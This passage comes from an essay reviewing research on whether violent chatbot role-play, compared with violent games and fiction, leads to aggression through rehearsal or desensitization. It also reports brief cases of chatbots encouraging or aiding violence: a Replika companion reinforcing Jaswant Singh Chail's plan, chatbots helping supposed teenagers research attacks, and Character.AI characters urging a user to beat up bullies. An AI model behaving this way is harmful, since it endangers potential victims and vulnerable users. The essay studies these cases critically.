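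In Scientific American, one researcher calls media violence a risk factor "worth paying attention to", while Ferguson dismisses the 2018 result with "They don't find much." Both are looking at the same number, and both reactions can seem reasonable. Suppose that aggression follows a bell curve and that games make every player slightly more aggressive, causing a correlation of 0.06, or *d* = 0.12. Games would then explain only about 0.4% of the variation in aggression. But the share of players above the level that only the most aggressive 1% used to reach would rise from 1% to about 1.4%, an increase of more than a third.

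Sceptics would object to almost every assumption in that example. The correlation may not be causal, the shift may vary from person to person, and people who score in the top 1% on a questionnaire about pushing and name-calling aren't necessarily violent criminals. The near-zero correlation with violent crime in the meta-analysis that Bowman and colleagues discuss supports the last objection.

Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, argue that the rival meta-analyses seem to conflict more than they do, partly because of how researchers report them. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* quotes their conclusion that the detrimental effects are "consistent, but small". A reply, *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, objects that their argument treats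 all the meta-analyses as equally sound. If several of the meta-analyses draw on the same biased experiments, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The American Psychological Association (APA) has increasingly distinguished aggression from violence. Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression* quotes the APA's 2015 resolution, in which it described the link between violent games and aggressive behaviour as one of "the most studied and best established". In 2017, the APA's own media division urged politicians and journalists to stop connecting violent games with serious real-world aggression. In a revised resolution in 2020, the APA still reported a small link with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but cautioned against blaming games for violence, and the same caution should apply to chatbots.

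### Why the same data lead to opposite verdicts

Meta-analyses of violent video games disagree partly because meta-analysts have to guess which studies are missing. Journals may prefer striking results, and researchers may not submit dull ones. If small experiments, such as those with eight boys in a group, are published mainly when they find something, the published average will be too high. Anderson and colleagues saw little sign of this in 2010. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2017 and found considerable bias in some groups of experiments. According to Ubaradka and Khanganba, correcting for this bias makes the laboratory effects trivially small. The correction is an estimate, because nobody has the unpublished results.

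Another reason is the choice of what to hold constant. Boys play more violent games than girls and get into more fights, so a survey that ignores sex could find a link between games and fighting even if games don't cause fights. But researchers can also control for too much. If violent games make players more hostile, and hostility makes them start fights, holding hostility constant would remove the effect researchers are looking for.

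This is part of the dispute over a 2019 study by Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein. They followed a preregistered analysis plan and found no link between violent games and aggression in British teenagers. They released their data, and *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) uses it to argue that the study controlled for too much and measured both aggression and violent play poorly. It reports a link after recoding how violent the games were and changing the controls.

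Better measurement is a legitimate reason to change a result. However, Przybylski and Weinstein had committed to their method in advance, whereas anyone reanalysing the data already knew that this method had found no link to aggression. The revised method would be more convincing if it predicted aggression in a new group of teenagers.

How researchers score someone's exposure to violence can change who counts as heavily exposed. Suppose one teenager plays a single game with a violence score of 4 out of 5, and another plays three games with scores of 5, 5 and 1. The second teenager ranks higher by maximum score (5 against 4) but lower by average score (3.7 against 4).

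In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026), Lacko, Machackova and Smahel use similar examples to defend their earlier study of Czech adolescents. They had surveyed the same young people every six months for two years and found little support for the General Aggression Model. Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman reanalysed the study and concluded that the original finding was unwarranted.

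A central issue is whether to compare teenagers with each other or with themselves. Comparing them with each other can show that heavy players are more aggressive than light players, but the heavy players may have been more aggressive before they began playing. Comparing each teenager with themselves tests whether they become more aggressive than usual after playing more violently than usual. Teng and Bushman argue that the second method can miss damage that built up before the study began. Lacko and colleagues reply that, if so, older participants should show different patterns from younger ones, and that neither team found this.

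Teng and Bushman did find that violent play predicted lower empathy, which was the one effect within people that supported the General Aggression Model. Lacko and colleagues report that this effect disappeared when they assumed all effects stayed the same over time, or when they accounted for the teenagers' initial aggression. They also found apparent errors in the reanalysis. One participant had played games scored 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's data gave the average as 4.

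Lacko and colleagues are defending their own work, and they concede that some of their results also changed with how they scored violent play. But their broader complaint is fair. They say Teng and Bushman called effects that contradicted the theory small and effects that supported it meaningful, even when the contradictory effects were larger. Almost any result can be reconciled with a theory that doesn't specify in advance how large an effect should be or when it should appear.

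Greitemeyer (2019), in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, found support for both sides. The study surveyed American adults and reached 980 of them again six months later. In the full first survey, people who played more violent games were slightly more aggressive (*r* = 0.15). But their own play didn't significantly predict their aggression six months later (−0.07), after accounting for their initial aggression, their friends' play, and their age and sex. Their friends' play did predict their later aggression (0.09).

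Greitemeyer concludes that violent games make players more aggressive and that this aggression spreads to their friends. But the participants' own results did not confirm over time that the games made players more aggressive. The participants also reported their friends' gaming and aggression, so the friends' scores may partly reflect how the participants saw other people.

Studies of violent role-play would face all these problems again, and exposure would be even harder to score. Someone might play one torture scene in a year of romantic chats, or mildly threaten a character every day. Researchers would have to decide whether to score the worst scene, the average scene or the total number of violent words, and whether to include deleted replies. They should decide before they see participants' aggression scores.

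### How large a chatbot experiment would have to be

The Dutch experiment and Lin's second study suggest adding two groups to a comparison of playing and reading. One group would role-play a peaceful scene with the chatbot, perhaps with Tam and Orrin settling their dispute over a drink, and the other would read those chats. Without these groups, if the people who role-played violence were the most aggressive, the cause might be the effort of typing or annoyance with the chatbot. If players and readers were equally aggressive, the researchers couldn't tell whether the violence had affected both groups or neither.

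The extra groups mean the experiment needs many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 between players and readers of violent stories, researchers need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 800 in total. To have the same chance of detecting that violence raises aggression by 0.2 more in players than in readers, they need about 790 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. If the true difference is only 0.1, the total rises to about 12,600.

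Online experiments can reach the lower end of that range, as Seetahul and Greitemeyer's study of 1,182 participants suggests, but a laboratory experiment with a few dozen students can't. If such a small experiment finds that chatbot role-play makes people much more aggressive than reading does, the most likely explanation will be that a small sample happened to produce a large difference, as with the eight Dutch boys.

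## Rehearsal: whether acting out violence makes it easier to do

An experiment might show that role-playing a fight made people more aggressive than reading about one, but even with thousands of participants, it might not show why. The rehearsal hypothesis combines three possible reasons. Acting out violence could make people more skilled at it. It could give them a script that comes to mind sooner in a real quarrel and a stronger intention to follow it. Or it could lead them to see violence as more justified. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone who role-plays beating a cheat in a tavern might become no better at punching but quicker to think of it, or more convinced that cheats deserve a beating.

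### Practising a punch and practising a threat

Athletes and musicians often use mental practice, going over a task in their imagination without moving. In 1994, James Driskell, Carolyn Copper and Aidan Moran pooled 35 studies of it. Mental practice improved performance by about half a standard deviation compared with no practice, while physical practice improved it by about three-quarters. Mental practice helped more when the task depended mostly on thinking than when it depended on strength or coordination. About half the benefit disappeared within two weeks.

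Imagining a movement can train it a little, but people in studies of mental practice usually concentrate on the movement itself. A chatbot user who types "I punch him" doesn't have to picture where to put their feet or how to keep their balance, so typed role-play is even poorer practice for a fist fight than deliberately imagining the punch.

A user who role-plays a threat practises the words he would use in a real one. If the chatbot plays a carter named Orrin, and the user types that he will tell Orrin's wife about the gambling unless Orrin pays up, he has written a complete blackmail threat. He also gets a reply, which he wouldn't get from a private fantasy. But wording that frightens Orrin might only annoy a real carter, so the user could also learn things that don't work on people.

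### How a violent script forms

The psychologist Rowell Huesmann developed the script theory of aggression in the 1980s. *Pervasive, hard-wired and male*, a study of how British adolescents view drunken aggression, divides a script into three parts: a situation that sets it off, a sequence of permissible actions, and the consequences. The scripts for drunken fights include rules for ending them. In the tavern scene, Orrin's cheating sets off the script and Tam's punch follows. A user who has Tam keep fighting after Orrin surrenders is writing a version without the usual rule for stopping.

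In Huesmann's theory, a child learns a script by watching other people or by trying something out. Recalling it, fantasizing about it or acting it out in play then makes it easier to remember. Later, a situation that resembles the original brings the script to mind. The person judges whether the act would be acceptable and would work, and may reject the script and look for another. If he uses it and gets what he wanted, he becomes more likely to use it again.

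Role-play with a chatbot would count as rehearsal in this theory, since it is both fantasy and play. But the theory also implies that the most brutal scenes aren't necessarily the most worrying, because it also matters how closely a scene resembles the user's own life. Few users will ever catch a carter cheating at dice in a tavern, but someone who has spent weeks role-playing jealous arguments with a partner could have a real one by text that evening, using some of the same phrases.

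Knowing a violent script isn't enough to make someone violent, because people usually judge a script before acting on it. A crime novelist who has plotted many murders can easily recall them but presumably wouldn't consider committing one. If role-play made violent scripts easier to remember but didn't change how users judge them, most users would think of the violent response and dismiss it. The danger would be greater for someone who already finds violence acceptable, or who is too angry or drunk to think it through.

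### Imagining yourself doing something

Craig Anderson, who later helped to develop the General Aggression Model, tested in 1983 whether imagining an act makes people intend to do it. He had students imagine a character doing or not doing various things, such as donating blood, and sketch the scene as a cartoon. Students' intentions shifted toward what they had imagined when they pictured themselves as the character, but didn't change in the same way when they pictured someone else. The shift was larger when they imagined the scene more times.

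This is the most direct support for the idea that role-play could affect intentions differently from a novel about somebody else. It also makes the philosophers' dispute over players and their characters matter in practice. A user who imagines that he is the one hitting Orrin resembles the students who drew themselves, while one who treats Tam as a separate person resembles those who drew someone else, even if the chatbot calls Tam "you" throughout.

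But donating blood is very different from beating someone. Many people approve of donating and have never got round to it, so imagining the visit may remove a small obstacle. Most people aren't already inclined to assault anyone, and imagining an assault could just as easily remind them why they wouldn't. Anderson also measured what the students intended to do rather than what they did, and people often fail to do what they intend.

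### Violent fantasies and later violence

If imagining violence works as rehearsal, people who fantasize about it should become more violent later. In a 2003 study of 4,458 children aged 5 to 12 in American cities, Nancy Guerra, Huesmann and Anja Spindler found that children who had witnessed more violence in their neighbourhoods were more aggressive. Among the older children, witnessing violence also led to more aggressive fantasies and more approval of aggression, which partly accounted for the link between witnessing violence and being aggressive. This fits script theory. But the children had seen real violence, which may also have frightened them and taught them that they needed to fight, whereas a chatbot user chooses to read about invented violence and can delete it.

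The longest-running data on violent fantasies come from z-proso, a study that has followed children who started school in Zurich in 2004. The latest analysis, *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025), used data from 1,555 of them. At ages 17, 20 and 24, participants reported how often in the past month they had thought about killing, injuring or humiliating someone.

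These thoughts became less common between 17 and 20. By 24 they had declined further among men but stayed level among women. This counts against a simple version of the rehearsal hypothesis, in which each fantasy makes the next one easier, because most people seem to grow out of violent fantasies even after much practice. People's rankings relative to one another were more stable. The standardized coefficient linking fantasies at 17 to fantasies at 20 was 0.51, so fantasies at 17 accounted for about a quarter of the variation at 20 (0.51² = 0.26).

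Childhood aggressiveness predicted violent fantasies in the late teens and early twenties, with a coefficient of 0.49 for boys and 0.27 for girls. Readiness to excuse violence at age 11 also predicted them, more strongly for boys (0.37) than for girls (0.13). Since these traits appeared years before the fantasies measured here, fantasies and violence may go together simply because both come from the same childhood temperament or upbringing. Rehearsal could still play a part, because the children may already have had violent fantasies at 11.

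Victimization is another possible common cause. *The association of polyvictimization with violent ideations in late adolescence* (Eisner, Averdijk and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same cohort, linked violent fantasies to having suffered several kinds of mistreatment. Eisner points out in Neuroscience News' *Young People Who Experience Bullying Are More Likely to Fantasize* that victims of crime often become offenders, but the 2021 study didn't test whether the fantasies led to violence.

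Comparing people's thoughts and behaviour at two ages helps show which comes first. In *Shaping aggressive personality in adolescence*, Murray, Obsuth and colleagues (2016) compared aggressive fantasies, aggressive behaviour and self-control at 15 and 17. Fantasies were highly stable, and only one of the links between a trait at 15 and a different trait at 17 was statistically significant. Script theory predicts that fantasies increase later aggression and that aggression strengthens the script. These results can support at most one of those effects, though two years may be the wrong interval to detect them.

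Studies of offenders tend to find closer links. Eisner and colleagues cite research in which rehearsing aggressive scripts predicted violence among convicted offenders, psychiatric inpatients and the general population. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* describes a study of 131 prisoners, who most often felt anger while imagining aggression. Those with a longer history of aggression were more likely to find these thoughts exciting. Excitement might therefore be a better warning sign than violent content, but the prisoners could also have been enjoying memories of what they had done.

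The same problem affects research on sexual violence. *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion* reports that 8% to 38% of people in community samples had fantasized about coercing or raping someone, while 50% to 80% of convicted sex offenders had fantasized about sexual violence. Some researchers call these fantasies "cognitive try-outs", and the offenders' fantasies tended to match their crimes. But if researchers ask about the fantasies only after the conviction, they can't tell whether an offender had the fantasy before the crime or is remembering the crime itself.

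Violent fantasies are also too common to predict much on their own. According to research cited by Neuroscience News, 50% to 80% of university students have imagined killing someone. Suppose 65% of a population has had such a fantasy and one person in 10,000 eventually kills. Even if every killer had fantasized about it first, only about one in 6,500 people with the fantasy would kill. Violent role-play may be rarer than a passing thought and take more effort, which could make it a slightly better predictor. Nobody has followed role-players for long enough to find out.

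### Arguing yourself into a belief

Third, rehearsal could work by persuading the person who does it. In 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a short talk from a prepared outline while others listened. The speakers argued for predictions they didn't already believe, such as that television would soon put most cinemas out of business. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the prediction than the listeners' did. On the other topic, speaking made no clear difference, and the speakers seemed to have improvised less. In a follow-up two years later, King and Janis found that improvising a speech changed people's minds more than reading one aloud.

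A chatbot user improvises constantly. Playing Tam, he might explain to the innkeeper why Orrin deserved it, answer the innkeeper's objections and think of better reasons as he goes. Someone reading the same speech in a novel is more like the listeners in Janis and King's experiment. If their result carries over, role-play should change attitudes more than reading does.

Whether the effect carries over depends partly on why the speakers changed their minds. One explanation is that people find their own arguments convincing because they choose ones that appeal to them. If so, it may not matter much that Tam is fictional, provided the argument also applies to real people, as "Cheats only understand force" does but "Orrin stole my wages" does not.

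The other explanation is that people feel uncomfortable saying something they don't believe, and reduce the discomfort by starting to believe it. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task had been fun. The students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable, presumably because those who received $20 could tell themselves that they had lied for the money. A role-playing user can likewise tell himself that he is playing a character, so this explanation predicts little change in attitude, at least while he keeps the game separate from his own opinions.

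Violent beliefs can also lead people to rehearse violence. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* cites a study of students and other volunteers in which people with violent beliefs were more likely to rehearse aggressive scripts and behave aggressively. A survey might therefore find more approval of violence among role-players only because people who already approved of it were drawn to violent role-play. To tell whether role-play changed their attitudes, the survey would need to measure those attitudes before they started.

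### Chatbots as training partners

The best evidence that people can learn from acting out a scene with a chatbot comes from programs designed to make them kinder. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) tested one that teaches people to resolve conflicts. All 40 participants watched a four-minute video and received a list of strategies. Half also practised arguments with a chatbot, which gave feedback and showed how the other person might respond to a different message. Each participant then had a dispute by text with one of the researchers, who didn't know whether that person had practised. Each side took ten turns, and participants knew they were talking to a real person.

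People who had practised made an average of 1.0 threats or other coercive moves, compared with 2.9 among those who had only seen the training material. They also appealed to each side's needs and concerns twice as often (3.0 times, compared with 1.5). The two groups didn't differ significantly on a quiz about the strategies, so practice seems to have changed people's behaviour more than their knowledge.

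In the units used in research on violent games, the difference in threats was about *d* = 0.7 and the difference in appeals to needs was about 1.2. These are several times larger than the usual effects of violent games, but an experiment with 20 people in each group can easily exaggerate an effect. The researchers also tested people immediately after training, in the same medium, and after telling them to resolve the dispute. They say they don't know whether the effect lasts.

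A greater difficulty is that the participants got coaching as well as practice. Someone who role-plays a beating normally has no coach, so two larger trials that separated practice from feedback are more informative. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 Americans comforted chatbots that played people with troubles such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Some had no help, while others watched two short videos, received feedback from an AI coach, or got both. The researchers counted how many people improved by more than measurement error could explain.

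*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studied 94 novice counsellors. Each exchanged text messages with three simulated patients, and half received feedback during the second conversation. The researchers used software to compare the counsellors' replies in the first and last conversations.

| Trial | Practice without feedback | Practice with feedback | Final test |
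|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues, 40 people | Not tested | 1.0 threats, compared with 2.9 after video training only | Dispute with a person |
| Kumar and colleagues, 968 people | 2.9% improved | 21.6% improved | Chats with a chatbot |
| Louie and colleagues, 94 people | Share of empathetic replies fell by 9.6 percentage points | Better questions and reflections | Chat with a chatbot |

On this evidence, a few short role-plays without feedback do little to build a skill, and some skills may get worse. However, *FaciliTrain (2026)*, a pilot of a program that teaches people to lead group discussions, found similar gains with AI feedback and with self-practice. Participants valued having names for techniques they had used by instinct, so even those who practised alone may have known what they were aiming for.

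Louie and colleagues suggest that counsellors who practised without feedback gradually stopped trying to be empathetic because the simulated patients responded in much the same way whether or not they were. By contrast, the patients consistently reacted sceptically to suggestions, and counsellors in both groups made fewer inappropriate ones. This explanation is especially relevant to violent role-play because, if it is right, people learn from whatever behaviour the chatbot rewards, including behaviour that nobody meant to teach.

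When Shaikh and colleagues asked an ordinary language model to act out a conflict, it gave in too easily, sometimes offering solutions when the user had offered none. They had to add extra steps to make the simulated opponent hold out until the user cooperated. No one has added such steps for Orrin. If he hands over the money whenever Tam threatens him, the user gets practice in threatening people and repeated evidence that it works. A chatbot's tendency to follow the user's lead makes that outcome more likely, though a character written as stubborn might resist.

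Tiredness could also explain the counsellors' loss of empathy, because the final conversation came near the end of a 75-minute session. The trial had no group that did something else between the first and last conversations, so it can't separate tiredness from learning. The feedback group's empathy didn't fall, but feedback may have kept its members alert.

Practice can also make people more confident without improving their skills. The counsellors who practised without feedback felt more confident about skills such as listening and asking open questions, even though their questions and reflections hadn't improved. Similarly, a user who always wins arguments with a chatbot could overestimate how persuasive or intimidating he would be to a real person.

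People's words also don't necessarily match their feelings. Kumar and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to how well they expressed it in the chats. Coaching improved their wording within minutes. Violent role-play could similarly make a user better at expressing cruelty without making him a crueller person, and a study that measured only his feelings would miss that change.

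Researchers have not run the opposite kind of trial, in which they would train people to threaten and humiliate others and then watch them do it to a stranger. Such training might not work as well. In Shaikh and colleagues' trial, the people who had only the video and the list of strategies made about three coercive moves in ten turns, despite instructions to resolve the dispute. Most people seem to know how to threaten someone already, so they may have less to learn from practising threats than from practising cooperation. They might improve more at subtler kinds of manipulation.

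### Learning without meaning to

People in the training trials knew they were practising a skill. Some chatbot users do the same on their own. Namvarpour and colleagues, for example, describe teenagers using companion chatbots to rehearse relationships. Someone who role-plays a tavern fight for fun isn't trying to learn anything, so transfer to real life might seem unlikely.

But learning doesn't require that intention. In memory experiments since the late 1960s, people who thought about the meaning of words remembered them about as well whether or not they expected a test. Anderson's students hadn't set out to change their intentions, and Janis and King's speakers hadn't set out to change their opinions. If Louie and colleagues are right, the counsellors learned to be less empathetic while trying to become better counsellors.

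People who learn a skill through practice don't always use it. Two of the people who practised with Shaikh and colleagues' program did fairly well on the quiz but appealed to the other side's needs only once in the final dispute. One of them cited being "stubborn by nature" and not wanting a rude person to get their way. The researchers conclude that training is unlikely to change someone who has no intention of resolving a conflict.

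The same limit should apply to violence. A user who has become good at threatening Orrin but has no wish to threaten anyone else won't use the skill. Rehearsal would matter more for someone who already wants to control a partner or take revenge on a colleague, because he would have a reason to use what he had practised. It could also matter in a sudden quarrel, when someone may give a practised reply before deciding whether he means it.

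Researchers could test this with the final dispute from the conflict trial. Some people would role-play a scene of intimidation and others would read one, and researchers would then count the threats each person makes in a real argument by text. This measure would be closer to the likely harm than a blast of noise. The comparison groups could be modeled on *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), which compares a specialized negotiation coach with ordinary ChatGPT and a written handbook, with the same amount of time for everyone. Equal time would prevent researchers from mistaking the effect of a longer session for the effect of role-play.

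### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

Criminal cases seem to offer the direct evidence that experiments can't. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, which compares chatbots with novels and games as forms of fiction, mention a man whose plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II was "actively encouraged by his AI companion". The man was Jaswant Singh Chail, and the companion was a Replika chatbot he called Sarai. The judge who sentenced him, Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, describes a more complicated sequence of events:

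| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Chail conceives the plan, by his own later account |
| February to April 2021 | He applies for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family |
| 9 November 2021 | He buys a weapon |
| 2 December 2021 | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 5 December 2021 | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
| 11 December 2021 | Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
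| 22 December 2021 | Sarai reassures him about acting earlier than planned |
| 25 December 2021 | He gives himself up to an officer in the grounds of Windsor Castle |

Chail had therefore formed the plan and armed himself before he used the chatbot. His belief that he was a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*, also came first. He told a psychiatrist that it began around April 2021.

The chatbot may still have made things worse. One of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought Chail had been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give him. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. But Chail told police that he abandoned the attack because he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this.

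Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence, which the prosecution's psychiatrist disputed. But he also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, followed by five years on licence.

The case is weak evidence about rehearsal because Chail doesn't seem to have been playing out a fictional attack. The only role-play Hilliard mentions is romantic, and the chatbot proposed it. In the extracts Hilliard describes, Chail was telling the chatbot about a real plan, and he came to believe he was communicating with an angel through the app. Unlike a user who invents a tavern fight and knows that Orrin doesn't exist, Chail had a real target and had lost track of what was real about Sarai.

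### Planning, role-play and what a single case can show

Reports about chatbots and violence often concern practical help with an attack rather than role-play. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* describes a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as distressed teenagers and asked ten popular chatbots about past attacks, weapons and possible targets. Eight typically helped. Such information can make an attack easier even if rehearsal has no effect. A chatbot that refuses all practical help could still let users rehearse violence extensively through role-play.

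This distinction is less clear on Character.AI. According to the Center, its characters went beyond giving help and encouraged violence in seven instances, including advising a user who was sick of bullies to beat them up. The company responded that it displays prominent disclaimers and that conversations with its characters are fictional. That defence is reasonable when an innkeeper urges Tam to hit Orrin, but much weaker when a fictional character is answering a user who appears to be asking about real bullies.

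When police or reporters reveal that an attacker used a chatbot, the first question is what they used it for. They might have asked for information, confided in a companion chatbot, acted out a violent story or got help with homework. Only acting out the story would be relevant to rehearsal as defined here, and identifying it would require the full chats, including deleted replies.

A record of violent role-play before an attack wouldn't show that the role-play caused the attack. Suppose that one in ten of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users plays out violent scenes, and that 5 in every 100,000 of these people would commit a serious assault this year whatever they did online. There would then be 60 attackers with a history of violent role-play even if role-play had no effect. Some of their chats would probably resemble their crimes, because people fantasize about what already preoccupies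 them.

Cases also come to light selectively, because investigators search the phones of people who attack someone, not those of people who only role-play attacks. If a chatbot talks a user out of violence, there is usually no crime to investigate. Chail's account is known only because he had already reached the castle.

A better study would compare attackers' complete chat histories with those of people of the same age, sex and criminal record who hadn't attacked anyone. If violent role-play were no more common among the attackers, that would count against a large effect. If it were more common, researchers would still need to know when it began, because people who have already decided to attack someone may seek out violent role-play as a result.

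## Desensitization: whether reactions to violence fade

Violent role-play could also affect people who never imitate it, by making them less upset when somebody gets hurt. A user who has read Orrin's pleas a hundred times might feel little when a stranger in the street asks for help. People certainly get used to fictional violence, but researchers disagree about whether this changes how they react to real victims.

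### Getting used to Orrin

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. People who move next to a railway line wake at every train for the first few nights and later sleep through them. In role-play, a user's pulse might rise by 10 beats per minute the first time Orrin begs. If each similar scene then produces 80% of the previous reaction, the second raises the pulse by 8 beats, the fifth by about 4 and the tenth by just over 1. Real reactions are less regular and tend to recover after a break or when something unexpected happens.

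The main worry about repeated exposure to violence is generalization, in which a weakened response spreads to things that resemble the original. It could spread from Orrin to another character, from chats to films, or from fiction to real people. Habituation, such as a horror film becoming less frightening on the third viewing, worries few people. In *The Thrill Is Gone, but You Might Not Know*, Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2015) complain that researchers have treated the two as a single process called desensitization. In their two studies of violent games, repeated play weakened players' arousal, both as measured in the body and as players reported it. Signs of generalization were clearer in the bodily measurements than in players' reports, so asking chatbot users whether they have become numb may not reveal much.

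Phobia treatment gives some reason to think that a reaction can fade in fiction and then in real life. Nexhmedin Morina and colleagues pooled 14 trials in 2015 and found that people who had faced their phobias in virtual reality also coped better with them in real life. But those patients wanted to lose their fear, and a therapist planned the sessions for that purpose. Becoming less afraid for oneself is also different from becoming less moved by another person's pain.

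Even someone who reacts less to real victims may still help them. Paramedics get used to blood and are more useful for it, while a very upset bystander may look away. Studies of desensitization can therefore measure three different things:

| Change | In the tavern example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker reaction to fiction | Orrin's begging no longer bothers the user | Pulse or guilt during further play |
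| Weaker reaction to real victims | Footage of a real beating bothers the user less | Pulse, brain activity or ratings of distress |
| Less help | The user walks past an injured man | Whether people help, and how quickly |

### Weaker reactions after playing

*The effect of video game violence on physiological desensitization to real-life violence* (Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman, 2007) reports the standard experiment on bodily reactions. 257 students played a violent or non-violent game for 20 minutes and then watched ten minutes of real violence on video. Those who had played a violent game had a lower heart rate and lower skin conductance during the video. They may have become less sensitive to violence, or the footage may have seemed dull after an exciting game. Showing some students a video that was upsetting but not violent would have helped separate these explanations.

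Other researchers record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. About 300 milliseconds after someone sees a picture that matters to them, the electrodes pick up a wave called the P300. Arousing pictures usually produce a larger wave, so a smaller wave after a violent photograph may mean the violence has less emotional impact. It may also mean the person is paying less attention.

Bartholow, Bushman and Sestir studied 39 experienced gamers in *Chronic violent video game exposure and desensitization to violence* (2006). Those who played violent games had smaller P300 brain waves in response to violent images. People with smaller waves also behaved more aggressively in a later task, even after the researchers accounted for general aggressiveness. A news report, *Violent video games desensitize players to real-world violence* (2005), said that playing such games "changes brain function".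 The study couldn't show that the games caused the difference, because the participants had chosen which games they played.

Engelhardt, Bartholow and colleagues (2011), in *This is your brain on violent video games*, dealt with this problem by assigning the games at random. From a pool of more than 2,000 students, they recruited people from the top and bottom quarters for previous exposure to violent games. Each student played a violent or non-violent game for 25 minutes and then looked at photographs, some neutral, such as a man on a bicycle, and some violent, such as a man holding a gun in another man's mouth. The average waves in response to the violent photographs, in microvolts, were:

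| Previous exposure to violent games | After a non-violent game | After a violent game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| High | 7.8 | 9.1 |

Among students with little previous exposure, the violent game reduced the response by *d* = 0.85. Among habitual players, the difference was in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that the habitual players may already have been too desensitized to react any less. They also acknowledge that another trait could make people both enjoy violent games and react weakly to violent pictures.

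The students then set the volume and length of a noise blast for a supposed opponent. On the first blast, before the opponent could provoke them, those who had played a violent game were more aggressive (*d* = 0.70). For students with little previous exposure, the weaker brain response statistically accounted for part of this difference. But the violent game raised aggression just as much among the habitual players, whose brain responses it hadn't weakened. Desensitization therefore can't be the only way the game made people more aggressive. It may not have caused the aggression in anyone, because the researchers controlled which game people played but not how strongly their brains responded.

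Each of the four groups had only about 16 students, so the figure of 0.85 is probably too high, as in the Dutch playground study. The much larger gap between habitual and inexperienced players (*d* = 1.30) also results partly from recruiting from the extremes.

### Reactions to pictures of pain

Studies of reactions to pain are especially relevant to chatbot role-play because the victim's suffering often matters more to the scene than the attack. Ewa Miedzobrodzka and her colleagues have shown players photographs of hands in painful situations, such as someone cutting a finger, along with harmless ones. In their earlier study of men, those who didn't normally play violent games had larger P300 waves for the painful pictures than for the harmless ones. Men who played more than eight hours a week didn't show this difference. After 40 minutes of a violent game, the response to painful pictures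 fell only among the inexperienced men.

The group then ran a similar study with 56 boys aged 12 to 16. *Desensitized gamers?* (Miedzobrodzka, van Hooff and colleagues, 2023) reports that playing *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 3* for 40 minutes didn't change the boys' P300 waves. Boys who played more violent games at home didn't have weaker responses either. The researchers did find a drop in a later wave, the late positive potential, which they associate with controlling emotions. The drop was statistically significant for painful pictures (*p* = 0.031) but not for harmless ones (*p* = 0.220).

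Miedzobrodzka and colleagues interpret this as modest short-term desensitization, but the evidence for that is very weak. Desensitization should reduce the response to painful pictures more than the response to harmless ones, and there was no sign of this (*p* = 0.897). All the boys played the violent game and did the picture task twice, so they may simply have become bored with the photographs of hands. They also rated the painful pictures just as painful after playing as before.

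Boredom is a less convincing explanation for the men's results, because it should have affected the experienced players too. However, the inexperienced men's response was stronger at the start, so it could fall further.

### Whether people help less

The best-known experiments on helping are in *Comfortably Numb* (2009), by Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson. They had 320 students play a violent or non-violent game for 20 minutes, then staged a loud fight outside the room that left an actor groaning with an injured ankle. Among the students who helped, those who had played a violent game took an average of 73 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those who had played a non-violent one. But similar proportions of the two groups helped, 21% and 25%, so the difference in speed is based on fewer than 80 people.

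Their second experiment took place outside a cinema, where a young woman with an injured ankle dropped her crutches. People who had just seen a violent film took longer to help her than people who had just seen a peaceful one. Among people still on their way in, those going to the violent film were no slower to help. If this result is right, watching violence is enough to delay helping, even when the viewer doesn't choose the violent act.

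In 2013, Morgan Tear and Mark Nielsen ran three further experiments on violent games and found no reduction in helpfulness. These results leave it uncertain whether people help less after playing, and all of them come from the minutes just after play.

### Two weeks of virtual killing

*Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful test of lasting effects. The researchers assigned 89 men who hadn't played violent games for at least a year to play one of two versions of *Grand Theft Auto V* for seven hours over two weeks. One group had to kill as many characters as possible and averaged 2,845 killings per person. The other group photographed the characters in a version without violence.

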